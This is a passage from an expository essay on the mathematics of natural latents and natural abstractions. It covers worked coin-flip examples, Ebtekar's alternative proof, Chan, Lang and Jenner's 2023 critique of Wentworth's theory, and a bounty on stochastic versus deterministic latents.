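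Wentworth and Lorell give a general test for exact natural latents. One exists if and only if the two observables are independent given some deterministic constraint between them, meaning a quantity that can be computed exactly from either one alone. The shared bit is such a quantity, but in the noisy copy example the only such quantity is a constant.

### Two thousand coin flips

The paper's numerical example uses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely before any flips. Carol flips it 1,000 times and finds the median, which for coin flips is the majority result. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Unless the coin is nearly fair, the two medians will almost certainly agree.

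The bias is the mediator because the two batches are independent once it is known. The redund is the median of the first batch, which the first batch determines exactly and the second determines approximately. To measure the error in that approximation, Wentworth and Lorell use a short Python script to sum over all 1,001 × 1,001 combinations of head counts, and get 0.058 bits. By the theorem, the bias determines Carol's median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

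They also check the answer by hand. A thousand flips locate the bias to within roughly 0.03 in either direction. The majority is in real doubt, with about 1 bit of entropy, only when the bias is that close to one half. Such biases make up about 6% of the possible range, so the average entropy should be near 0.06 bits. A more careful calculation with the normal distribution, which uses none of the script's formulas, again gives 0.058 bits.

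The published formulas are slightly off because they count fewer than 500 heads as one outcome and more than 500 as the other, which leaves out an exact tie. The script counts a tie as heads. A tie has a probability of 1 in 1,001, so the omission hardly changes the result.

Wentworth and Lorell leave readers the exercise of improving the bound from 0.12 to 0.058 by treating the two redundancy errors separately. The first batch contributes no error, so 0.058 needs to be counted only once. The same normal approximation puts the true value, the entropy of Carol's median given the bias, at about 0.04 bits. The theorem's general bound of 0.12 is therefore roughly three times too high in this case, though still small enough to be useful.

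The example illustrates only the first theorem. The median isn't a natural latent over the two batches, because it doesn't mediate between them. If a coin's first batch had 900 heads, its second will probably have about 900 too, and knowing only that the majority was heads doesn't account for this.

### What the theorems assume

The agents have to agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, because a different division can give a different natural latent. In the shared-bit example, if one observable contains both copies of S and the other contains the two private tosses, the observables are independent, so their natural latent is a constant and no longer includes S. The choice of variables was already a point of contention in Chan, Lang and Jenner's review of the earlier theory.

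Each latent also has to mediate, meaning that X₁ and X₂ are independent given that latent, but only according to the model of the agent who uses it. This makes the condition much easier to apply to a mind, since it refers to what the mind believes. It still excludes some minds, because if Bob's latent explains only half the connection between X₁ and X₂ in Bob's model, Alice has no guarantee that he has her concept.

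The theorems' most fragile assumption is that the agents make equal predictions. The theorems tolerate small errors in mediation and redundancy, but Wentworth and Lorell have no general result for agents whose predictions are only approximately equal. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* presents this as a potential weakness of their core theorem.

An invented example shows that two agents can nearly agree on probabilities and still have very different natural latents. Let X₁ and X₂ be strings of 10,000 random bits. Alice thinks the strings are always independent. Bob thinks they are independent 99.9% of the time, and that in the other 0.1% of cases the second string is a copy of the first. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, so they would seldom find a bet worth making. Alice's natural latent is a constant. Bob's specifies whether there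 was a copy and, if so, which string it was. It mediates exactly, and either string determines it to within about 0.01 bits. But its entropy is about 10 bits, because the strings share 10,000 bits in the 0.1% of cases where one is a copy, and Alice's constant contains none of that information.

A proof that the theorems hold for approximately equal predictions would be valuable. One reader noted that a superintelligence may be only slightly better than people at predicting some particular part of the world. If so, the proof would imply an approximate mapping between human concepts and the superintelligence's concepts for that part. The pair's version for Solomonoff inductors avoids some of the difficulty, but another reader replied that it does so by having both agents observe exactly the same data, which may just move the assumption of agreement elsewhere.

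The first theorem also suggests a way to use an AI's knowledge without understanding all of it. A person and an AI begin with the same predictions about some future observations. The person cares about a redund, and the AI has a mediator. The AI then gathers information, and the person works out the redund from the AI's mediator without making the observations. The reader who described this scheme also saw its main limit, which is that people often care about things that ordinary sensor readings don't determine. For instance, two cameras may both show a patient lying still without either showing whether the patient is in pain.

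### Existence and learning

Neither theorem shows that a particular system has a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell say that one does not always exist, even approximately, and that the interesting cases are usually approximate. Besides the gas and a biased die, they give an example from Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the present one. Suppose that over some period one part of the state almost certainly stays the same while the rest is thoroughly scrambled. The first and last states then share the conserved part and are otherwise roughly independent, so the conserved part should be an approximate natural latent between them. These examples are informal and have no error bounds.

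The theorems also leave open whether real minds learn natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell argue that many will. A system that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel should favour the smallest mediator. A system that has to keep working when some of its inputs fail should track information it can get from several places, and the natural latent is the largest latent of this kind. Both arguments are plausible, but they are about what selection pressures favour, and neither proves that brains or trained networks respond this way. In the discussion of the paper, Wentworth and Lorell said that anyone trying to apply the theory directly to large language models was probably very confused about it.

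### Two versions of the paper

The coin calculation is older than both versions of the paper. It appears in a post by Wentworth and Lorell, *Natural Latents: The Math*, with the caveat "Assuming I simplified the gamma functions correctly". They then wrote up the theory for the proceedings of ILIAD, a conference on the mathematics of AI alignment, in a version dated 17 March 2025. They later judged this version mediocre and replaced it in September with a paper of the same title.

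The main difference is the definition of redundancy. In the March version, Wentworth and Lorell use stochastic natural latents, which require only that removing any one observable loses no information about the latent. The latent may contain randomness that nobody can recover from the observables, and this causes two problems. First, a natural latent with an unrelated coin toss attached is still a natural latent, so two natural latents contain the same information about the observables but need not determine each other.

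The second problem is that Alice's and Bob's latents belong to different models, and the observables alone don't determine how their random parts are related. Wentworth and Lorell had to add an "independent latents" condition, which requires the two latents to be independent given the observables. Alice can always meet it by using new random numbers to generate another version of her latent from the observables, but the guarantee then applies to that version. This complication disappeared in September because a latent that is a function of the observables has the same meaning in both models.

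The simpler definition gives a stronger conclusion, but fewer latents satisfy it. A coin's exact bias fails the September definition because no finite number of flips can determine it, so a real-valued bias has unlimited entropy given the flips. Someone could round the bias, say to the nearest tenth, but coins with the same rounded bias could still differ, so the two batches of flips would remain slightly correlated and mediation would become approximate too. When they released the September paper, Wentworth and Lorell believed that every stochastic natural latent implied a comparable deterministic one, which would have removed this problem, but their proof turned out to have a fatal flaw.

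The revision also left a small inconsistency in the biased-die example. In both versions, the example starts from the fact that any 999 of 1,000 rolls give about the same estimate of the bias. This satisfies the March definition, but the September definition would require each roll on its own to reveal the bias. Wentworth and Lorell then recommend treating the rolls as two batches of 500, which fits the new definition much better.

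### Ebtekar's proof

Aram Ebtekar posted a second proof of the first theorem on LessWrong, covering both the March and the September versions, which he had worked out as an exercise to improve his own understanding. He is an outsider to the paper but not to the community around it. His profile on the site describes him as "MATS 7 scholar, Anthropic fellow, CHAI visitor, polymath". Anthropic is an AI company, and CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Wentworth has been a mentor in MATS, but the profile doesn't list Ebtekar's mentor, so it doesn't show whether Wentworth trained him. The two have been in contact, since Ebtekar has joined discussions under Wentworth's short posts on the site.

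Ebtekar also has a research subject of his own, algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. He replaced the diagrams with ordinary information theory. In the notation used above, the proof of the September theorem comes to three lines:

H(R | M) = H(R | X₁, M) + I(R; X₁ | M)

≤ H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | M)

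≤ 2ε_red + ε_med

The first line, by definition, splits the uncertainty about R that remains once M is known into the part X₁ would remove and the part it would not.

The second line bounds each part. The first part is at most H(R | X₁), because knowing M as well as X₁ can't increase the uncertainty about R. The second part is what X₁ reveals about R once M is known. It is at most what X₁ reveals about R and X₂ together, which is I(X₁; X₂ | M) plus whatever X₁ adds about R when X₂ is also known. That addition is at most H(R | X₂), the uncertainty about R that remains once X₂ is known. The third line substitutes the assumed errors.

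This proof confirms the published bound, including the factor of two. It uses none of the paper's techniques, so a mistake in the Dangly Bit Lemma or in the rules for combining diagrams would not affect it. The second line also solves the coin exercise, since H(R | X₁) is zero and H(R | X₂) is 0.058.

The March theorem takes more work to prove because its redund may contain private randomness. Ebtekar's proof uses interaction information, the amount by which knowing a third quantity changes the information that two others share. This amount is the same whichever of the three is treated as the third, so he can use the independent-latents condition to limit how much one observable can add to what is known about the redund from the mediator and all the other observables. He then adds the limits for all the observables. With two observables, the total is twice the sum of the three errors, which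 matches the bound in the March paper.

Ebtekar's proof makes slightly weaker assumptions than Wentworth and Lorell's. His version of the September theorem is stated for any two separate groups of observables, so it covers the practice of collecting many coin flips into two batches. He also notes that the proofs work almost unchanged if program lengths replace entropies. Each latent is then a particular object, which avoids assigning a joint probability to two agents' private concepts. He thinks some readers may find that assignment philosophically suspect.

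The algorithmic form is not entirely new, because Wentworth and Lorell had already worked with Solomonoff inductors. A reviewer of that work was encouraged that natural latents carried over to the algorithmic setting, since this suggested that they were more than a by-product of thinking in Bayes nets. Ebtekar's proof is better evidence for this because it uses no Bayes nets, whereas the pair had built an algorithmic counterpart of them. But, as Ebtekar grants, Wentworth and Lorell's diagrams have the advantage of letting them reason directly about causal structures with many variables, where algebra of this kind soon becomes hard to follow.

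Of the four degrees of outside contribution, Ebtekar's proof is checking, with a little extension. It is good evidence that the central result no longer depends on its authors' word, since a reader trained in information theory can verify the result in a few minutes. It is much weaker evidence that others could lead the research, because somebody else had already decided the question was worth asking, and Ebtekar started with a statement he had reason to think was true and a proof to compare with his own.

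### Attempts to use the theorems

Alfred and Jeremy began a project on natural latents at the research group Dovetail to get experience with the proofs. One reader asked whether anyone had turned the proof into an algorithm that constructs the translation between two agents' latents. Such an algorithm might eventually map an unfamiliar Bayes net onto a human one.

An algorithm would first have to find natural latents. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* proposes looking for a latent that maximizes the sum of the information it shares with each observable while keeping its own entropy low. This target is simpler than the two conditions, and the post presents it as likely to be easier to compute.

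For two observables, a short calculation supports the proposal. Each latent's score is I(X₁; Λ) + I(X₂; Λ) − cH(Λ), where c is the penalty per bit of entropy. The sum of the first two terms is at most 2H(Λ), because neither observable can share more information with the latent than the latent contains. The sum is also at most H(Λ) + I(X₁; X₂). An exact natural latent reaches both limits, so no other latent can score higher if c is between 1 and 2.

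In the shared-bit example with c = 1.5, S scores 1 + 1 − 1.5, or 0.5. Using all of X₁ as the latent scores 2 + 1 − 3, or 0, and a constant also scores 0, so S ranks above both trivial latents. Maximizing the score over all possible latents in a large system could still be very hard, and where no exact natural latent exists, the highest-scoring latent need not come close to satisfying either condition.

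## The 2023 formalisation and critique by Chan, Lang and Jenner

Ebtekar could check the natural latent theorem in three lines because Wentworth and Lorell had stated it precisely. The theory before natural latents was much harder to check because Wentworth had spread it over many posts that built on one another and had given most of his definitions and proofs informally. A reader could easily mistake a conjecture for a theorem. In March 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published *Natural Abstractions*, in which they tried to separate the conjectures from the theorems.

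Jenner wrote most of the post and divided the hypothesis into separate claims. Lang, who did the work as a MATS participant, wrote most of the mathematics. Chan wrote most of the survey of related research. He had recently co-written a study of whether small neural networks trained on the same task learn the same thing.

Chan, Lang and Jenner relied on Wentworth to confirm that they had understood him and to tell them things that were not in his posts. He told them that the proof of one result he had hoped for was wrong, and that the first theorem in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* had an incorrect proof sketch and might be false. He described an unpublished new version of the Telephone Theorem, and said he was less confident in his formal definitions of redundancy than in most of his other claims. Someone who worked only from the posts could have spent months extending a result that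 Wentworth no longer believed.

### Nine separate claims

Chan, Lang and Jenner mainly distinguish the universality hypothesis from the redundant information hypothesis. They break these down into nine claims. The first, that the world allows good summaries, is a background claim that hardly anyone disputes.

The universality hypothesis consists of four claims: most minds learn subsets of the same abstractions, those abstractions form a roughly discrete set, any sufficiently general mind can learn all of them, and both people and machine learning models use them.

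Hopes for alignment depend on the claim about general minds. If people and an AI each learned a different part of the same set of abstractions, the AI could think almost entirely in concepts that people lack. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of someone who has never seen snow and has no concept of it, but who would pick one up after moving somewhere cold and seeing it a few times. If the claim is true, people should be able to learn an AI's unfamiliar concepts in much the same way, except where the AI tracks more detail than a human brain can hold.

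The other four claims make up the redundant information hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, natural abstractions are functions of redundant information, which can be defined precisely in mathematical terms. Most information in the universe is not redundant, because physical things interact locally and noise and chaos destroy most signals as they travel.

The first of these holds in only one direction, because redundant information need not be a natural abstraction. A gear's speed and temperature are both redundant, so any formula that combines them is redundant too, but nobody would call most of these formulas natural. Redundancy alone therefore can't explain why minds would settle on speed and temperature as separate concepts.

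### The Telephone Theorem

The Telephone Theorem describes what happens to information as it passes through a long chain of intermediaries, as in the children's game of telephone. Suppose each player receives a whispered "yes" or "no" and a sealed card that is either red or black, and passes both on. Players mishear the whisper 10% of the time, but they never change the card. If fair coin tosses decided the original word and colour, the first player starts with 2 bits of information. The information about that starting pair falls to 1.53 bits after one pass, 1.32 after two, 1.08 after five and 1.01 after ten. It levels off at 1 bit because the whisper eventually carries no information about the original word, while the card still shows the original colour.

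In the general case, the stages form a Markov chain, with X₀ as the starting state and X₁, X₂, … as the later stages. Wentworth summarises each stage by fₜ(Xₜ) = P(X₀ | Xₜ), the probabilities that someone who sees only stage t would assign to the possible starting states. This summary includes all the information Xₜ contains about X₀. The theorem is that it converges to a limit as t increases.

The proof has four steps.

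1. Information about X₀ cannot increase along the chain, because a later stage receives only what earlier stages pass on. It also cannot fall below zero, so it must level off.
2. Choose a small number ε and go far enough along the chain that all later losses together come to less than ε. Then for any k, I(X₀; Xₜ) − I(X₀; Xₜ₊ₖ) < ε.
3. This difference equals I(X₀; Xₜ | Xₜ₊ₖ), the information that stage t would add about the start for someone who already knew stage t + k.
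4. Since that information is tiny, the probabilities calculated from both stages are nearly the same as those calculated from Xₜ₊ₖ alone. They are also exactly the same as those calculated from Xₜ alone, since the later stage adds nothing to the earlier one. The summaries at the two stages must therefore nearly agree.

Chan's formal proof makes the approximations in the last step precise. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, indicates their size. If the chain has only 0.0001 bits left to lose, two later observers' probabilities for any event about the start differ on average by at most about 0.6 percentage points.

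Wentworth valued the theorem because it suggested an easier way to find abstractions. A researcher could solve equations to find quantities that are equal in two distant places, instead of averaging over every possible state of the noise between them.

Chan, Lang and Jenner think readers, and sometimes Wentworth, inferred more from the theorem than it supports. In their appendix, *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), they quote him using it to argue that distant parts of a system interact through a fairly low-dimensional summary. The theorem places no limit on the summary's dimension. If the players passed along an encyclopedia without changing a word, the theorem would still hold, and the surviving summary would be the whole encyclopedia.

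Summarising the project, Wentworth wrote that information is "either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run", but the summaries at neighbouring stages may get closer and closer without ever being exactly equal. Suppose a row of draughtsmen copy a line, each working from the previous copy and making errors half as large as the previous person's. The errors shrink so quickly that even the thousandth copy gives a good idea of the original length, yet no two copies match exactly, so no quantity is perfectly conserved. Wentworth discussed such cases in his original post, but Chan, Lang and Jenner suspect that many people who know the theorem only from summaries have missed them.

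His unpublished version drops the chain. It starts with many variables that together carry information about some target, and repeatedly deletes the variable whose removal loses the most information. If there are 1,000 variables and the target has 5 bits of entropy, the average loss is at most 0.005 bits per deletion, so at some point even the largest loss from deleting a single variable is no more than 0.005 bits. At that point, removing any one of the remaining variables loses almost nothing, so the information they still carry about the target is redundant.

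Wentworth hypothesised that interesting abstractions would appear at these plateaus. However, the argument does not guarantee that any information is left at a plateau. If a single variable contained all the information about the target, the procedure would delete it first, and the others would be redundant only because none of them carried any information.

### What survives resampling

The original Telephone Theorem depends on a chosen sequence of layers, and different choices can give different summaries. Wentworth's next definition needed only a set of variables and their joint probabilities. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, he uses pencils as an example. Someone who doesn't know that pencils are usually wood with a graphite core could learn this from many different pencils, so forgetting any one of them would not matter much.

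Wentworth turned this idea into a procedure. Begin with the actual values of all the variables. Pick one at random, erase it, and draw a new value from its probability distribution given all the others. Then repeat this many times. Redundant information is whatever the final state still reveals about the original one:

redundant information = I(X⁰; X^∞)

Here X⁰ is the whole original collection of variables, and X^∞ is the collection after endless resampling.

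In the earlier shared-bit example, redrawing X₁ replaces its private toss but leaves the shared bit S unchanged, because X₂ still determines S. Resampling therefore erases the private tosses and keeps S. With a bit and its noisy copy, each redraw has a 10% chance of an error. These errors accumulate until no information about the original is left, even though the two variables initially shared 0.53 bits of information.

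Statisticians already use almost the same procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to draw samples from complicated distributions. They want the samples to stop depending on the starting point as quickly as possible, and redundant information slows this down. Wentworth was interested in the information about the starting point that is lost slowly or never.

A coin of unknown bias shows why the definition is hard to make precise. Suppose every bias is equally likely beforehand, and someone flips the coin 1,000 times, then repeatedly redraws one flip given the other 999. If heads were ahead at the start, their lead halves, on average, after about 347,000 redraws and eventually disappears. With 2,000 flips, the halving takes about four times as long, and with infinitely many it never happens. Whether the coin's bias counts as redundant information therefore depends on whether the number of flips or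 the number of redraws goes to infinity first. In *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner list the order of these limits among the details still to be settled.

The definition can also count too much as redundant. If a system consists of two copies of every variable, resampling one variable at a time preserves all the information. To isolate information that is present in many places, the procedure has to resample several variables at once, which raises the question of how many.

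Wentworth later proposed a different definition, the minimal latent, which is the smallest latent that makes all the variables independent. This is close to the natural latents that he and Lorell developed afterwards. Chan, Lang and Jenner sketch an argument that the minimal latent contains only redundant information. If you know every variable except one, the known variables have no uncertainty left, so they are trivially independent of one another and of the missing variable. Knowing all but one of the variables is therefore enough to make them all independent. The minimal latent must be contained in any information that does this, so redrawing the missing variable can't destroy it.

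A similar sketch connects the Telephone Theorem's summaries to redundant information. Chan, Lang and Jenner did not turn either sketch into a proof, and they were not sure the second would work.

They also compare Wentworth's definition with partial information decomposition, an existing approach that divides what two sources reveal about a target into shared, unique and combined parts. Researchers listed the properties a good measure of the shared part should have, then proved that no measure could have them all. Wentworth told Chan, Lang and Jenner that the approach did not suit his purposes, because it concerns small systems and he expected a satisfactory definition only for very large ones. He may have been right, but his answer made the theory depend even more on infinite limits.

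### Koopman–Pitman–Darmois and maximum entropy

Even if researchers could find a system's summary, they would still need to describe the remaining detail, and that description might be very complicated. Wentworth hoped to show that the description usually has a simple form.

Wentworth began with the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. Suppose you collect independent measurements to estimate an unknown quantity. For coin flips, you need to keep only the numbers of heads and tails. For normally distributed measurements, you need only their count, sum and sum of squares. For most distributions, however, no summary of fixed size contains everything relevant, and you have to keep all the data. The theorem states that, under mild conditions, a fixed-size summary exists only for the exponential family. In these distributions, probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of features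 of the data, with weights that depend on the unknown quantity.

Wentworth's generalisation allows the variables to influence one another, as long as each interacts directly with only a few others. Let X be the n variables and Θ the unknown quantity. If a summary with far fewer than n dimensions captures everything X reveals about Θ, then the distribution has roughly this form:

P(X | Θ) = (1/Z) × exp[U(Θ) · Σ gᵢ] × h × (exceptions)

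Each gᵢ is a set of features of one small group of neighbouring variables, U(Θ) gives their weights, h does not depend on Θ, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Some factors are exceptions to this form, but they involve only a small share of the variables.

Lang proved a slightly more general version than Wentworth had written down, covering undirected networks as well as Bayes nets, whose connections have a direction. *Natural Abstractions* describes this as an easy consequence of Wentworth's strategy, though a few technical conditions still needed clarifying.

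The exponential family matters because, given the average values of certain features, the distribution with the greatest entropy belongs to it. The Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, for example, is the most random distribution of velocities with a given average energy. Wentworth hoped that natural abstractions in general would work like energy in a gas, so that once you knew them, everything else would be as random as possible.

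To prove this, Wentworth wanted to apply his generalised theorem to resampling, with the original state of the system as Θ, the state after endless resampling as X, and the redundant information as the summary. This requires the redundant information to be low-dimensional and the resampled variables to interact sparsely. For the second requirement, he relied on another theorem about how the resampled distribution factors.

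Wentworth's yearly post for 2022 was still hopeful about a proof. By the time Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote their review, he had told them that the proof was wrong, that he had no other evidence for the claim in that form, and that it had an 80% chance of being false. This removed the main reason for connecting the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem with abstraction, though it doesn't affect the physics of gases, which never depended on his theorem. So Lang's proof confirms a theorem whose relevance to the programme was already in doubt.

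### Information that nobody can decode

Chan, Lang and Jenner first criticise the theory's use of information theory, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another but ignores how hard that information is to extract. Their example is a one-way permutation, a scrambling function that is easy to apply but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. A message and its scrambled version have the maximum possible mutual information because each determines the other, yet someone who has only the scrambled version can't learn anything useful from it.

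This matters for shared concepts because people who hope that an AI will share human abstractions mean that someone could recognise those abstractions inside it with a feasible amount of computation. Suppose Alice's concept is a string of 128 bits and Bob stores only a scrambled version. By every measure in the theory, they have the same concept. But if Alice had to unscramble Bob's version by guessing, at a billion guesses a second, she would need on the order of 10²² years.

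Wentworth replied that he agreed completely and that this had been his main subject for the past month. Natural latents have not solved the problem. The later translation theorem guarantees that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, but doesn't limit how long it takes to compute. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth and Lorell still list the choice of representation among their main open questions.

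The scrambled concept is an extreme case. Bob has good reason to avoid it, because he has to use his concepts and so needs to store them in a form he can read quickly. But that form may still be hard for Alice to read. One reviewer of the post argued that the programme needs more learning theory, which studies what a mind can learn from limited data with limited computation. Unlike information theory alone, such a theory could rule out scrambled concepts on the grounds that no realistic mind would acquire them.

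### Which variables to start from

Every version of the theory starts with a system already divided into variables, and Chan, Lang and Jenner show that a different division can change which information counts as redundant. Consider two particles on a line that are always on the same side of a central point. If the variables are the two positions, either one reveals which side both particles are on, so this information is redundant. A physicist could equally well describe the system by the particles' centre of mass and separation. Only the centre of mass reveals the side, so the information is no longer redundant.

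Changing the description can remove all of the redundant information. Suppose the side is left or right with equal probability, and each particle's position varies independently around a typical point on that side, following the same normal distribution. The centre of mass and the separation are then independent, so they share no redundant information, whereas the two positions share about 1 bit, even though both descriptions contain the same facts.

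Wentworth answered that the local structure of physics strongly favours some divisions over others. Nobody has a reason to define a variable that mixes the states of five widely separated patches of space, and an agent's senses would not normally mix them either. Within a single patch, the choice of description does not affect the shared information. He added that resampling should redraw small groups of variables together, so that a few closely linked variables wouldn't count as an abstraction.

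One of the three replied that the centre of mass and the particles' distances from it are a perfectly reasonable description, even for many particles spread over a wide area. The same author also doubted that researchers could separate harmless local changes from harmful global ones, because many small changes to overlapping neighbourhoods can add up to a change that involves the whole system.

A physicist who commented on the post had met the same difficulty when trying to define the branches of a wavefunction in quantum mechanics. He and several others in his field also use locality to choose the variables. Their definition has to give the same branches however someone redescribes each patch of space, but it may give different ones if the redescription mixes distant patches. This supports Wentworth's answer, since researchers with a different aim also found locality the best place to start.

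Locality is a good reason to prefer some variables over others in a gas or a gear. It helps much less with things that have no obvious arrangement in space, such as the words of a language or the internal activity of a neural network, where somebody still has to decide what counts as a patch. Natural latents didn't remove this problem, because the 2025 theorems assume that both agents already agree on the observables.

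### Infinite distance

The Telephone Theorem describes a limit at infinite distance, but people use concepts at ordinary distances. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that a gear's rotation speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, though noise would have erased any trace of it in another galaxy. An observer who kept only the information that survives until the end of the universe would discard rotation speed as irrelevant, along with almost everything else people care about.

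Wentworth agreed with this too. He had been working on finite systems for a couple of months, and he said in a later reply that they were harder than he had expected when he wrote the original posts. He conceded that the reviewers' instincts here might be better than his.

Natural latents largely resolved this objection. The first theorem applies to two regions at any distance, and its error bound, ε_med + 2ε_red, doesn't involve taking a limit. An observer can check whether rotation speed is an approximate natural latent over two patches of a gear without considering what happens far away.

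Chan, Lang and Jenner also asked whether abstraction has distinct levels or changes gradually. In the telephone game, the whisper still carries 0.08 bits about the original word after five passes, and the theorem does not determine whether that is enough to count as part of the summary. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems can measure the errors of a proposed latent, but they don't show that the world has a gap between concepts that work well and concepts that hardly work.

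### Theorems that stop short of the main claims

Wentworth had described the core theory as 80% "nailed down" and called abstractability "basically proven" if his proofs held up. Chan, Lang and Jenner disagreed with both. Abstractability is a claim about low-dimensional summaries, but no theorem had shown that the summaries were low-dimensional.

Chan, Lang and Jenner also found that the mathematics defined all the redundant information in a system at once, without dividing it into separate concepts such as speed and temperature. It therefore did not support the claim that natural abstractions are discrete. There was no selection theorem for universality, meaning a proof that training or evolution pushes minds towards natural abstractions. They thought examples and intuition made many of the claims plausible, but did not consider the theorems significant evidence for most of them.

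Wentworth basically accepted this criticism. He said he had been "a bit overexcited" when he called the claim proven. His experience with physics had led him to assume that a conserved quantity would also be small, which he now thought was arguably false in general.

Natural latents have filled some of these gaps. The translation theorem supports a conditional form of universality, because two agents who make the same predictions must agree about a natural latent if each one's latent mediates. The theorem doesn't show that training produces agents of this kind, so it is not a selection theorem. Wentworth and Lorell have also had some success dividing a summary into parts, as with the wires and transistors of a circuit.

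They have made no general progress on dimension. An exact natural latent contains all the information that two regions share, so for two identical encyclopedias it contains an entire encyclopedia. Whether most physical systems have small summaries is still an empirical question, and Chan, Lang and Jenner thought that experiments might settle it better than proofs.

### Doubts about the purpose

Chan, Lang and Jenner agreed that abstraction is important for alignment and were glad that somebody was working on it, but they were less sure that other research had to wait for a theory of it. They compared such a theory to measure theory, which gives probability its rigorous foundations. People do a great deal of useful probability without knowing any measure theory, though someone could argue that they should learn it first. Researchers might likewise make progress on agents and values with only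 an informal idea of abstraction. The three regarded the comparison as a reason for caution, not a refutation.

Wentworth did not expect to persuade them in writing. He thought people would see the need for a theory of abstraction only after they had themselves tried to solve problems about agents and repeatedly failed because they lacked one. He may be right, but outsiders cannot evaluate this reason without doing years of similar work.

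They also disagreed about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Wentworth thought that researchers in this field paid too little attention to what a network's internal parts correspond to in the world. Chan, Lang and Jenner replied that this was already one of the field's central concerns. They argued that researchers know what a network's inputs mean and can test ideas about what its later parts represent by tracing how the network transforms those inputs. Wentworth answered that every network is a circuit with known inputs, so if knowing the inputs were enough, nobody would have trouble understanding networks. He thought the method had worked mainly on small, simple circuits, such as those that detect edges in an image. One of the three agreed that it breaks down as circuits get larger, so the remaining disagreement was over whether a theory of abstraction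 would do better.

### Waiting for a mathematician

Chan, Lang and Jenner's broadest criticism was of how Wentworth worked. They complained about the lack of major experiments and the limited use of earlier research, but they wrote most about precision. A single counterexample refutes an exact claim and shows what needs repair, whereas a critic of a claim with several possible meanings has to refute each one, and so ends up doing most of the work. Wentworth defended his informality as deliberate.

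Another possible defence is division of labour, in which one person produces ideas and rough proofs while others formalise, test and explain them. Chan, Lang and Jenner agreed that this can work very well if there are people to take on the later steps. They were the first to fully formalise either the Telephone Theorem or the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, although both had been public for about 18 months. Wentworth had also hoped that a mathematician would tidy up the limits in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, but none had. Chan, Lang and Jenner concluded that researchers generally should not rely on others to finish their work unless the field can ensure that somebody will.

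Chan, Lang and Jenner completed formal proofs of the two theorems for which Wentworth had already written fairly detailed sketches. They did not prove his claims about redundancy and minimal latents, for which he had given little more than an intuitive argument. They didn't think filling such gaps was the best use of anyone's time, because a better framework for finite systems might make the results obsolete. Natural latents soon replaced much of that part of the theory. An outsider who checks a rapidly changing research programme may therefore finish a proof just as its founder moves on to something else.

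By the four degrees, their post is both explaining and checking, with a little extension in Lang's more general theorem and in the explicit claim that abstractions are discrete. The explanation clearly succeeded, since readers said they would use it to introduce other people to the subject. The checking produced two proofs that no longer depend on Wentworth's authority and a list of objections that he mostly accepted. The post is weaker evidence that outsiders could have continued the programme alone, because much of what the three learned about its state came from Wentworth in private.

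One of them later reviewed the post and stood by its criticisms, but was less sure that it had been useful. The reviewer had the impression that people discussed natural abstractions much less than in 2023, and guessed that this was because newer kinds of safety research had attracted more attention, Wentworth was writing less about the subject, and he no longer mentored in MATS, where junior researchers used to come across his ideas.

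## A conjecture, a bounty, a failed proof and a new proof

Between April 2025 and August 2026, outsiders put a lot of work into one technical question about natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell had two definitions, a stochastic one and a stricter deterministic one, and wanted to know whether the stricter one excluded anything that mattered. They offered a prize for a proof that it didn't, then published their own proof, which turned out to be wrong and took almost a year to replace.

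### Two definitions and a conjecture

Both definitions include the mediation condition, I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε, for a latent Λ over the observables X₁ and X₂. They differ in redundancy. For a stochastic natural latent, someone who knows one observable would learn almost nothing more about Λ from the other:

I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) ≤ ε and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ≤ ε

For a deterministic natural latent, each observable alone must leave almost no uncertainty about Λ:

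H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

The deterministic condition is stricter. Knowing X₂ cannot remove more uncertainty about Λ than remains once X₁ is known, so every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one.

Wentworth and Lorell worked out the deterministic version in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* because it makes the proofs much shorter and gives better error bounds. It risked leaving out much of what a Bayesian agent's model contains, but they conjectured that it leaves out nothing essential. Under the conjecture, any two observables that have a stochastic natural latent with error ε also have a deterministic one with roughly the same error, though the two latents may be different quantities.

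Carol's two batches of 1,000 flips of a biased coin show what the conjecture would mean. The batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the exact bias mediates between them perfectly. Someone who has seen either batch would learn roughly half a bit more about the bias from the other, so the three stochastic errors total about 1 bit. But the exact bias fails the deterministic condition.

If the bias is rounded to the nearest tenth, either batch leaves only about 0.33 bits of uncertainty about the rounded value. Mediation gets worse, because the batches still share about 0.9 bits once the rounded value is known. The three deterministic errors add up to about 1.5 bits, 50% more than the total stochastic error for the exact bias. The conjecture is that, whatever the observables are, some deterministic latent does about this well.

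### The bounty and its replies

On 21 April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof. An error of 2ε or 3ε would be acceptable, but the bound had to hold for large errors as well as small ones and shrink to zero along with ε. They might also pay part of the prize for a counterexample, depending on how thoroughly it ruled out any similar result.

They could already prove the exact case. If two observables have an exact stochastic natural latent, you can sort their values into blocks so that both observables always fall in the same block and are independent within it. The block's label is then a deterministic natural latent. Approximate latents are harder because the blocks can blur into a continuous band. If one batch of 1,000 flips has 503 heads, the other will usually have between about 460 and 550, and nothing in the data marks where one block ends and the next begins.

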